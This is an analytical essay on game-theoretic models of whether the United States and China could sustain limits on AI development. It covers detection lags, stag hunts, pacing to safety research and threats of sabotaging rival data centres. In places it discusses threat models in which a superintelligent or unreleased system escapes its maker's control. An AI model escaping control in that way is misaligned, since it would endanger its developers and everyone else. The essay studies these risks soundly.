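| Chance per quarter that the contest ends (h) | Effective discount factor | Longest tolerable lag | Lowest detection chance per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 13 quarters | 5% |
| 0.10 | 0.855 | 4 quarters | 17% |
| 0.25 | 0.713 | 2 quarters | 40% |
| 0.50 | 0.475 | cooperation fails | cooperation fails |

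If the game has no foreseeable end, a government can deter a breach even if it would take more than three years to discover it. The limit falls to a year at h = 0.10 and six months at h = 0.25. At h = 0.5, even the fastest detection fails to deter a breach, because the effective discount factor is already below 0.5. False alarms raise the required chance of detection. If an alarm that both sides see goes off in 5% of quarters without a breach, the required chance rises to 15% with no foreseeable end, 27% at h = 0.10 and 50% at h = 0.25.

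Nobody knows h, but forecasts of AI progress give a sense of scale. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, discussed theirs in Davos on 20 January 2026. According to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), Hassabis put the chance of AI with human-level cognitive abilities by the end of the decade at 50%. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei thought AI might be better than people at everything in one to two years, or a little longer.

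If the arrival of such a system decided the contest, even odds of its arriving by the end of 2030 would imply an h of about 3% and a tolerable lag of eight quarters, while even odds within eighteen months would imply an h of about 11% and a lag of four quarters. A government would calculate these lags if it accepted both the forecast and the winner-takes-all premise, but neither man said that the first such system would decide anything between the two countries.

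The calculation also favours cooperation because it leaves out any increase in the cheat's chance of winning. At h = 0.10 and a lag of four quarters, compliance is worth 20.7 points and cheating 19.7, excluding what each side gets when the contest ends. Suppose that winning instead of losing is worth 30 points, as much as ten quarters of mutual cooperation. If secret development then shifts even one percentage point of the chance of victory from the victim to the cheat each quarter, cheating is worth more than compliance.

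### The pressure to deploy first

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled the last move of such a contest. Two states can each deploy AGI worth V at a cost of I. With probability π the system is safe, and the state that deployed it (the leader) receives all of V. Otherwise there is a disaster and each state loses D. The leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower's is −(1 − π)D, so the difference between them, πV − I, does not depend on D. A state therefore prefers leading to following whenever V is greater than I/π, however terrible the disaster would be.

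To break even, V must exceed a higher threshold, (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because a state in it deploys at an expected loss to avoid the larger loss of coming second. If π is one-half, I is 10 and D is 100, the region runs from 20 to 120. At V = 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50. A worse disaster widens the region. Raising D to 1,000 leaves the lower threshold at 20 but moves the upper one to 1,020.

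States face more pressure to deploy when they mistrust each other's competence. If each state believes its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and the other's only 50%, the lower threshold falls from 20 to zero when D is 100. Each would deploy a system of any positive value, believing that it was protecting the world from the other's system.

Tan's result depends on comparing leading with following. Both states would avoid the losses if neither deployed, but the model takes the rival's acceleration as given, rather than as a choice that a threat could deter. The result therefore explains why a state that had given up on restraint would race, but doesn't prove that two states able to watch each other would have to give up on it.

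Tan does consider how monitoring would change the contest. Early on, a state has time to be careful if reliable monitoring shows that its rival is years from being able to deploy. Near the end, when monitoring shows that the rival is close, the state that is behind may rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. Tan proposes pairing verification with a promise to share the prize. In the example above, giving the follower a quarter of the prize doubles the lower threshold to 40, and an equal split removes the incentive to go first. But the winner would have to honour the promise once it no longer needed the loser's cooperation.

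*The Nuclear Fallacy*, a January 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the case without algebra. It compares AGI to a product with a 50% chance of exploding. In a normal market nobody would build it, but governments that expect the winner to take everything will, because they see certain defeat as worse. On this account, the fear of mutual destruction, which restrained the nuclear powers, becomes "a baseline condition" of the race. The article shares Tan's vocabulary, including the "suicide region", so the two are probably one argument rather than independent support.

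### What a rival could observe

Even a government with years to respond must first recognise a breach. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons why it might fail to. The essay criticises mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Its objections apply equally to reciprocity, which also depends on noticing a breach.

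Governments that look for chips, data centres and compute may miss other advances that could matter as much, such as new algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning from less data. The essay's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model, released in January 2025, needed less money and infrastructure than American frontier models and surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

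Such proxies can mislead in either direction. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips and infer a bid for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, when Beijing was only preparing a national cloud service. It might also miss a powerful new architecture. The DeepSeek episode is evidence of poor warning but not of hidden cheating, since the company released the model itself and there was no limit for it to break.

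AI could also advance faster than intelligence agencies can collect and interpret evidence. The extreme case is the "fast takeoff" described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a jump to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. No agency could detect that in time. A government that suspected a breakthrough would have to wait for better evidence or attack, and knowing that its rival faced the same choice would give it a reason to attack first. How much weight this deserves depends on how likely a fast takeoff is, and the essay claims only that the chance is above zero.

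Development is also spread over many laboratories, some with several sites. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, and more in Europe. Lax security at American laboratories helps Chinese intelligence monitor them. Leading Chinese firms increasingly publish open models, which helps the United States, but their laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. China might therefore learn of an American breach sooner than the United States learned of a Chinese one. Whether China can profit from cheating depends on how quickly the United States detects it, so the United States would have more reason to refuse a bargain, even if China could monitor American laboratories well.

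Finally, spying can itself cause conflict. An agent with enough access to measure a laboratory's progress may also have enough to steal its methods, and the target can't easily tell which the agent intends to do. AI Frontiers expects both governments to respond with tighter secrecy and perhaps with false information that makes them look further behind. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly tolerated some of each other's spying, yet botched missions still nearly caused dangerous escalation.

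AI Frontiers still argues that deterrence could work if governments tracked more indicators, including algorithms, talent and energy, and set clear thresholds for acting. It gives no estimate of the detection lag, so the four problems it describes explain why the lag could be long but do not establish that it exceeds the four quarters, or two, that a bargain might withstand.

In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps notes that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because much of the meaningful progress lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. She also sees openness as a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its work may lose out to one that hides it. Miles Brundage doubts that outward signs alone could show whether computing power is being used for an authorised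 purpose. Both still think monitoring can improve. Kreps favours publishing evaluations and tracking compute, and Brundage thinks checks built into hardware and software could supplement what outsiders see.

### Distrust of limits in Washington and Beijing

At Davos, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist* suggested to Amodei that his company could slow down. Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" for both sides to slow down. He wanted the United States to stop selling chips to China instead, which would leave the competition between him and Hassabis. He was confident that the two of them could work it out. Hassabis also thought a slightly slower pace might be good, and said it would take coordination.

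Amodei did not say whether the problem was detecting a breach or punishing one, so his remark only partly supports the pessimistic view. His company also competes with Chinese developers. But his alternative, withholding chips, follows from the problem he described, because it limits what a rival can do and so depends less on knowing what happens inside the rival's laboratories.

Amodei and Anthropic made similar arguments elsewhere. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in June 2026 that a new essay by Amodei treated cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies. Anthropic argued in a paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should decide "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. Both rely for safety on a lead in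 AI, which does not require China to keep its word but gives it no reason to hold back.

American officials who have negotiated with China have other reasons for caution. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind. It cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity negotiations under President Barack Obama, which Washington now believes left American companies at a disadvantage. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, urged the Trump administration to approach AI diplomacy with "clear-eyed expectations". Officials with this history in mind might sign a limit only if they could detect a breach early.

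Chinese officials have their own grounds for suspicion. Jake Sullivan has said that they see American proposals for limits as a trap, which is easier to understand given that a cap at current levels would preserve the American lead. China could also argue, as the Los Angeles Times points out, that American companies are the ones racing towards the most dangerous threshold. If so, it is not obvious why China should accept a restriction to stop them.

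Each government's precautions increase the other's distrust. Americans who think a deal cannot be enforced favour chip controls, which deepen Beijing's suspicion. Distrust would also hinder inspection. If Chinese officials believe that a limit is a trap, they are likely to see the inspectors as part of it, and their refusal to admit inspectors would look like concealment to Washington.

### Whether anyone could win outright

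The end-of-game argument depends on its premise that one side can win. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that zero-sum, winner-takes-all thinking has "seized Washington", including most think tanks, and raises the risk of war, possibly over Taiwan.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, have described how the first country with superintelligence might win. According to AI Frontiers' summary, it could gain far better cyber weapons, drones and missile defences, and large numbers of tireless AI workers would turn its capital directly into labour. The resulting "strategic monopoly" would let it restrict or eliminate its rival's AI programme. In repeated-game terms, the loser could no longer retaliate. Tan assumes a similar outcome. He reasons that waiting is safe in a nuclear standoff because the victim of a first strike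 can strike back, but he sees no such second strike against a state that has AGI.

The political scientist James Fearon disputes that point in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that a country which loses the race to AGI but keeps its nuclear weapons remains too dangerous to invade and can still resist coercion over its vital interests. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To overcome a nuclear deterrent, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

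A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could make the task harder by adding decoys. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of success. A cyberattack on the defender's command systems might work for a time, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender recovered. The defender could also isolate those systems more thoroughly from outside networks.

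Missile defence has similar weaknesses. A state could build missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory. Russia, worried about American missile defences, has already worked on a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

Fearon allows for exceptions. AGI might help the first country to use it seize or defend marginal territory, and he discusses Taiwan, where better targeting could help an attacker. If one side alone could find every flaw in its own networks while disabling the other's, its conventional forces might gain a great deal in the short run. His argument would fail if AGI could control people's minds on a large scale. He finds it hard to discuss policy usefully if AGI can do anything the laws of physics permit.

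Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the stakes of the competition depend on whether nuclear deterrence survives AI. If it does, there will still be significant limits on what either country can force on the other, but if AI undermines it, one state could dominate.

Fearon's military argument is stronger than Tan's, because he explains how a weaker state could respond at each step, while Tan assumes that it could not. But his argument only partly restores the repeated game. Nuclear weapons would let the weaker state refuse a demand to surrender, but they would not give it a proportionate way to punish a broken AI limit, since a threat of nuclear war over a training run is hardly credible. Resuming development would be a more fitting punishment, but it would have little effect if the cheater were already too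 far ahead to catch. One state's advantage could therefore end reciprocity in AI even if the weaker state kept its independence.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that leaders' expectations about AGI affect stability whatever the technology can do. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, urges military leaders to see the competition as an existential contest rather than an extension of earlier arms races. The h in the table is a government's own estimate, so it may stay high even if Fearon is right.

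## The view that shared danger or the threat of sabotage can hold restraint with little monitoring

The pessimistic case depends heavily on the assumption that a state does best by racing while its rival holds back. A government that feared losing control of its own AI would rank the outcomes differently, since the system could ruin its maker along with everyone else. Two governments with that fear would each want to hold back as long as the other did, and they could sustain restraint with weaker monitoring than a prisoner's dilemma requires. A separate argument relies on the threat of sabotage instead of shared fear.

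### The stag hunt

Game theorists call the resulting situation a stag hunt, after a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one can leave to catch a hare. Suppose each side gets 4 points if both restrain their AI development, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it restrains alone.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
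| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing. Each side does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. A side that expects the other to restrain has no reason to cheat even in a single round, so restraint can survive without any threat of later punishment.

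Each side's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will restrain with probability q, restraining is worth 4q to A and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so A should restrain only if q is at least 2/3. If each government thinks the other is equally likely to restrain or race, racing is worth 2.5 and restraining 2, so both will race even though both prefer mutual restraint.

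Promises do little to raise q, a government's belief that its rival will restrain itself. As the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990, a side that intends to race also gains if the other restrains (3 points instead of 2), so it would promise restraint whatever it planned to do. Monitoring is more useful because a racer can't produce evidence of restraint as easily as it can make a promise. Suppose a government starts at even odds and has a monitoring system that would catch a secret race with probability d and never gives a false alarm. If the system detects nothing, Bayes' rule raises q to 1/(2 − d), which reaches the 2/3 needed to justify restraint when d is one-half. The system could therefore miss half of all secret races and still be good enough. A government that starts with q at one-quarter would need a system that catches 83% of them.

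Monitoring also has a different purpose in a stag hunt, where a government watches its rival for reassurance, than in a prisoner's dilemma, where it watches so that it can punish a breach. In a stag hunt, a government that is holding back benefits from letting its rival see that it is. That could make inspection easier to negotiate, as long as the evidence arrives before either side has committed to racing.

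Some developers have described their own preferences in these terms. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* recounts an exchange at Davos in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well. If both men meant what they said, their preferences are those of a stag hunt. But they run companies, and governments may not share these preferences, because a government might fear a rival state more than it fears the technology.

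### How much danger it takes

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when AI development becomes a stag hunt. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to AGI. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the other still finishes first with probability x, which is below one-half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

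Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. If the gain is larger than the cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, they are in what the report calls a coordination game, which has the same structure as the stag hunt. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so a shared cost of 1 leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, while a shared cost of 3 puts them in a coordination game. At a cost of 3, each country gets 6 if both take the baseline path, 5 if it accelerates alone, 3 if both accelerate and 1 if only the other accelerates.

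These payoffs also determine how much each country must trust the other. A country that takes the baseline path does better by c minus the gain if its rival does the same, but forfeits the gain if its rival accelerates. Baseline is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also choose it is at least the gain divided by c. Once the danger is great enough to make mutual restraint possible, further danger lowers the required chance. In the example, it falls from 2/3 when c is 3 to 1/5 when c is 10.

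The model includes the full harm even when the careful country wins the race. If only a system built in haste caused harm, a careful country could prevent the disaster by finishing first. With the same numbers, it would then do better to stay careful even against a rival that accelerated, provided that c was above 8. Whether restraint alone can protect a country therefore depends on whether the danger comes from the race as a whole or only from the system that wins it.

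Abraham and colleagues also consider a game that lasts until someone builds AGI, with smaller returns in each round before that. Suppose those returns follow Axelrod's payoffs and the shared cost is 1, which is too low to produce a stag hunt in a single round. Grim trigger then makes cheating unprofitable only if the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below one-half. They acknowledge that the grim-trigger threat, too, depends on detecting a breach.

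Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the danger is easily great enough to sustain restraint. They start from the two premises of those who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and act rationally to survive. They derive three dangers from these premises. A rival might attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its maker if it escaped control. And whoever controlled the system at home could override the rest of the government, ending the liberal democracy the race was supposed to protect.

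Their illustration gives each side 10 if both restrain and 1 if both race. If only one side restrains, one gets 2 and the other gets 0. The printed table gives the 2 to the side that restrains alone, but their argument requires it to go to the side that races alone. On that reading, a state should restrain if it thinks there is at least a 1/9 chance that its rival will too. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect because the gap between the two equilibria is so wide. But the table assumes that gap, so the low threshold only shows what follows if leaders see the stakes this way.

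Another of their examples shows how a frightened state might still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A state concerned only with its survival will go ahead. Evidence that lowered the second figure below 10% would reverse the decision, even if it did not prove that China had no project.

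The argument is weaker where leaders don't share the three fears. A ruler who expected to control the system might welcome the concentration of power, and the threat to liberal democracy gives Beijing no reason to stop. The risk of attack depends on AI giving the winner a decisive advantage, which James Fearon doubts. If he is right, states have less to gain from winning the race, but one of the main reasons to fear it is also weaker, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

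### Leaders, laggards and a moratorium

The countries in these models are equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one to be ahead. In its model, each state either pauses, which removes the risk of catastrophe, or races, which carries a 15% risk. The states end up in one of four "worlds", depending on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from an uncontrolled system and the uncertainty about what it takes to build one.

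| World | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both states pause |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| Preemption | Both states race |

Whether a state prefers racing to losing safely depends heavily on the harm a catastrophe would do. The model sets the value of a safe win at 1. If losing safely is worth 0, a state certain to win a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe would expect 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is the harm from catastrophe. It would rather lose safely once C is more than about 5.7 times the value of winning. If losing safely is worth 0.3, because the winner shares some of the benefits, the figure falls to about 3.7. In the full model, which adds the chance of losing the race, a smaller prize for the winner also makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, as does moderate uncertainty about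 whether superintelligence can be built.

Preemption dominates when the states are nearly level, because a little less caution could then decide the race. Subversion makes monitoring the laggard more important than monitoring the leader, because a leader afraid of catastrophe may pause regardless of what it sees, while a laggard may race in the hope of overtaking it. If the United States is ahead, its view into Chinese laboratories would matter more than China's view into American ones, although Chinese laboratories are probably harder to observe.

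Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly recognise the cost of losing control. They cite open letters from researchers, a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and a finding that 64% of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But voters and researchers don't decide whether a government races, and Trump's opposition to limits suggests that he weighs the cost of losing control differently. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. None of the model's four variables represents monitoring, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of verification could make a moratorium infeasible even if both states would benefit from one.

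### Pacing AI to safety research

Between the extremes of pausing and racing, governments or firms could develop AI only as fast as safety research makes it manageable. Amodei, who had said at Davos that an enforceable slowdown would be very hard to achieve, called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026. Later that month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* under what conditions two firms would pace themselves without a government forcing them to.

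Each firm in their model chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster arrives at rate λ and permanently ends both firms' profits. In the general model, λ can rise with the frontier's distance above the threshold, but the example here keeps it constant.

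Before any disaster, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profits at a rate of e^(αA₁ − βA₂), where α is greater than β. The firm's own progress raises its profits proportionally more than equal progress by its rival lowers them. The firm discounts future profits at rate r. Development costs nothing, so the danger is the only reason to slow down.

Suppose both firms start on the safety threshold. If they pace along it forever, each earns 1/(r − g(α − β)) per unit of current profit. If they race forever, each earns 1/(r + λ − (α − β)). With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 0.4 and racing is worth 1/(2 + λ). Both firms therefore do better by racing when λ is below 0.5 and by pacing when it is above 0.5.

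The model has three regions, separated by two values of λ. Racing adds capability faster than pacing by 1 − g. When both firms race, their extra profit growth is (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example. If λ is below 0.5, the extra growth outweighs the danger, and the firms can't sustain pacing. When a firm races against a rival whose path it can't affect, its extra growth is (1 − g)α, or 1 in the example. If λ is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. If λ is above 1, the pacing strategy is an equilibrium and always racing is not.

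These equilibria are Markov perfect, meaning each firm responds only to the current capabilities and safety threshold. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up. A leader can race ahead for a while, then pause to let its rival draw level, after which they proceed together. The firms don't need a record of past violations, but they do need to know each other's current capabilities.

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of its rival. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with the same values of α, β, r and g, in which danger rises with distance and is equivalent to a constant λ of 0.9. The leader is on the safety threshold. If its rival will race whatever happens, the leader gets 0.3448 per unit of initial profit by racing from the start, and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing again. The leader therefore races, although both firms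 would do better if they could rely on each other to pace.

Pacing is also harder when AI is already well ahead of safety research, because the firms must wait through a dangerous period without growing before they can pace safely. At a constant λ of 0.75, two equally capable firms would rather race than wait if they were more than about 0.04 above the threshold. Faster safety research makes restraint more attractive. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two boundaries from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, so a danger that previously put the firms in the middle region would now rule out always racing.

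A government might not behave as this equilibrium requires. The leading firm in the model accepts losing its lead because it expects a safer and more profitable future. A government that values being ahead for its own sake might refuse to let its rival catch up at any level of danger the model covers.

### How long a lead can stay hidden

Firms don't reveal everything they build, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between building a model and deploying it. A model earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it. If one firm secretly races while the other paces, the racing firm gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. The rival races from then on, but it never closes the gap because both firms now move at the same speed.

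With a constant λ, the cheat's payoff is a weighted average of two simpler ones. It would earn 1/(1.5 + λ) in the example if the rival never noticed, and 1/(2 + λ) if the rival raced from the start. The second has a weight of e^(−(1.5 + λ)L), which shrinks as the lag grows. Pacing is worth 0.4, so the firms can sustain it as long as this average is no higher. Setting the two equal gives the longest tolerable lag,

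L* = −ln[0.8(2 + λ)(1 − λ)] / (1.5 + λ),

for values of λ from 0.5 up to 1.

| Danger (λ) | Both race | Cheating is never noticed | Longest tolerable lag | Largest tolerable hidden lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.417 | 0.526 | pacing fails | pacing fails |
| 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 or more | 0.333 or less | 0.400 or less | unlimited | unlimited |

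When λ reaches 1, a firm that cheats earns no more than it would by pacing, even if its rival never notices, because the added danger to itself at least offsets the gain. The firms then need no monitoring. Below that level, the tolerable detection lag rises sharply with λ, more than doubling as λ goes from 0.75 to 0.9.

The lags can't be converted to years, because the model's unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability, and nobody has measured that for AI. They can be compared with the discount rate instead. A future payoff loses about 55% of its value to discounting over 0.27 units and about 84% over 0.61 units. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, the limit was a loss of 50%. A cheat that shares the danger can therefore have a longer head start before cheating becomes worthwhile.

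No lag is short enough to guarantee pacing. Two firms that are level can also remain stuck in a race, even when λ is above 1. The faster firm sets the danger for both, so a firm that slows down alone gives up profits without making anyone safer. This is consistent with the earlier result about the high-danger region, which concerns strategies that must be sensible from every starting point, including those where one firm is ahead and can reduce the danger by slowing down.

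The treatment of hidden models probably makes the result too favourable to restraint. A laboratory could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and a government could use one for espionage, so the cheat would start to benefit long before a rival saw the model. An unreleased model could also escape control, which would favour restraint by making secret racing more dangerous.

Both sides must also believe in the danger. Suppose, extending the example to governments, that Beijing puts λ at 0.9 and Washington puts it at 0.4. Washington would prefer to race even if it could see that Beijing was pacing, so better monitoring of Beijing would not change its mind. Whether pacing can last depends on the government less worried about disaster. Evidence about the risks of AI could then encourage restraint more than evidence about the rival.

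The model describes profit-maximising firms. Fudenberg and Koh suggest in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they don't model governments. They point out that the model's firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, so firms that also counted the harm to society would find pacing easier. Governments would probably count more of that harm, but they may also care more about relative power, which the firms value only for its effect on profits.

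### Slow news and too little trust

A firm may also learn late that a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models this delay with two firms that develop at full speed until each decides to stop permanently. The danger comes from advancing the frontier, so it ends once both have stopped, and both can keep profiting from the technology they already have. When one firm stops, the other learns of it after a random delay that averages 1/ω.

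If each firm could see immediately when the other stopped, they would never push the frontier past a certain point. Beyond that point, each would stop if it expected the other to follow quickly. If the other firm learns of the stop only after a delay, its technology keeps improving while that of the first firm to stop stands still, and the danger continues until both have stopped.

In an example with r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, each firm gets 10 units per unit of current profit if both stop at once, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops but its rival never does. Stopping first is better than racing forever if the average delay in the news reaching the rival is less than 15 time units. With longer delays, racing forever is an equilibrium, because each firm expects the other to continue and neither gains by stopping alone. There are also equilibria in which both stop, so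 slow news makes endless racing possible but not certain.

Fifteen units is a long delay when a continuing race would end in disaster after one unit on average. Stopping first can still be worthwhile because the reward for mutual restraint is large. At the threshold, the firm needs to give only about 5% weight to the case in which its rival learns of the stop in time, after allowing for discounting and the risk of disaster. If news of a stop travels fast enough, the race ends in every equilibrium, and the expected overshoot past the ideal stopping point shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

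These results assume that each firm knows the other is rational. The second half of the paper allows for a rival that never stops, whatever it sees, which economists call a "crazy" type. Among governments, this could be a leader who doesn't believe in the danger or whose political survival depends on racing. The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks the other is to be rational.

With low trust, both firms race forever in every equilibrium, and disaster is certain. With intermediate trust, they may stop together immediately, but they may also race forever because neither will stop first. With high trust, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival seems too likely to keep racing. The chance that two rational firms race forever is then at most the square of the ratio of the threshold odds of rationality to the actual odds. If the actual odds are twice the threshold, that chance is at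 most one in four.

Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can weaken restraint at first and strengthen it only when the news becomes faster still. When firms plan to stop together, each is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If the rival is rational and has stopped, waiting for proof gives the firm a payoff of 4.1 when news takes four time units on average and 6.9 when it takes one, compared with 10 for stopping at once. If the rival will never stop, waiting keeps the firm from falling behind. Faster news reduces what the firm loses by waiting when the rival has stopped, so the firm may no longer be willing to stop on trust.

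Suppose each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being rational. When news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, stopping together immediately is an equilibrium. When it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. Restraint becomes possible again when news is faster still, but then one firm stops first and the other follows once it hears.

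Better monitoring therefore doesn't always help, but in the example this warning applies only to a narrow range of beliefs, which the published formulas put at roughly a 7% to 12% chance that the rival is rational. Above that range, as news gets faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together becomes unworkable. Below about 5%, no improvement in the speed of news is enough. Other values of r, λ, α and β would give different ranges, and nobody knows which values fit Washington and Beijing.

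The paper also identifies a case in which greater danger encourages racing. If existing technology remained dangerous after both firms stopped, each firm would weigh the danger that further progress added, not the total. Firms already facing a severe risk would have less future to protect, so they would be more willing to increase that risk. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, danger also continues during a pause, but safety research eventually removes it. Shared fear therefore supports restraint best when leaders believe that stopping, or waiting for safety research, would make them safer.

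Like the pacing model, Fudenberg and Koh's model is about firms, though they mention in a footnote that the analysis may apply to states. The model assumes that stopping is permanent, which fits states poorly because a government that ends a project can restart it. They note that their results would change if stopping were reversible, because a firm could threaten to resume racing. That threat could support earlier restraint, but it could also sustain a race beyond the limit they derived.

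### Sabotage in place of reciprocity

Mutual assured AI malfunction is meant to deter even a state that isn't afraid of its own AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project with covert cyberattacks or, if necessary, physical attacks on data centres. Fudenberg and Koh mention a 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as another attempt to base cooperation between the United States and China on this kind of threat.

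A government using grim trigger punishes a breach by racing too, while a saboteur tries to take away the cheat's lead. The threat of sabotage can therefore work between governments that expect few later rounds, even if they haven't agreed on a limit. Each needs only to believe that the other will act before a project gives its owner a decisive advantage.

When restraint depends on the threat of sabotage, the deadline for detection is set by the project's completion rather than by the discount factor. If a project takes eighteen months and sabotage takes six months to prepare, the saboteur must learn of the project within a year. A breach of an ordinary training cap might do little harm if the other side discovers it late, but a saboteur that misses the deadline may never get another chance.

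The threat of sabotage also has to be reliable. Suppose a state would gain G from a successful bid for dominance and lose K if a rival sabotaged the bid. If the rival detects and disables the project in time with probability d, the bid has no expected gain when d is at least G/(G + K). The rival must succeed half the time if the gain equals the loss, and 90% of the time if the gain is nine times the loss. The proposal is therefore hardest to enforce when dominance is worth the most. Leaders who also fear the technology itself expect a lower G, so the threat of sabotage can deter them with less reliable monitoring.

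A government that could not observe its rivals' projects well would have to decide whether to attack on weak evidence. Suppose an attack would do it 20 units of harm through the risk of war and lost trade, a successful rival project would do it 100, and an attack stops such a project 80% of the time. Attacking is then better than waiting if there is more than a 25% chance that the project is real. If that chance starts at 5%, and an intelligence alarm sounds for half of real projects and 5% of innocent ones, an alarm raises it to about 34%. The government would attack, although almost two-thirds of such alarms would be false.

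Besides detecting a large computer, the saboteur must therefore learn whether the project is a bid for dominance or a commercial service, how close it is to completion, and which facilities an attack would have to disable. After a covert attack, it must learn whether the project has stopped or moved elsewhere. The target must also recognise the attack as a response to its project. If it thinks the attack was unprovoked, it may retaliate instead of stopping. The observability problems that AI Frontiers raised apply to each of these judgments.

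Katzke and Futerman describe the same threat as a danger of racing. They say a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack data centres or chip factories, hoping the war would stay limited. It might use cyber or conventional weapons, or possibly even tactical nuclear weapons. They think a state could race without a serious risk of conflict only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project or believed they could win the race themselves. They consider secrecy unlikely because the project would have to be so large. If they are right, each government already has some reason to expect sabotage, whether or not anyone announces a policy of it.

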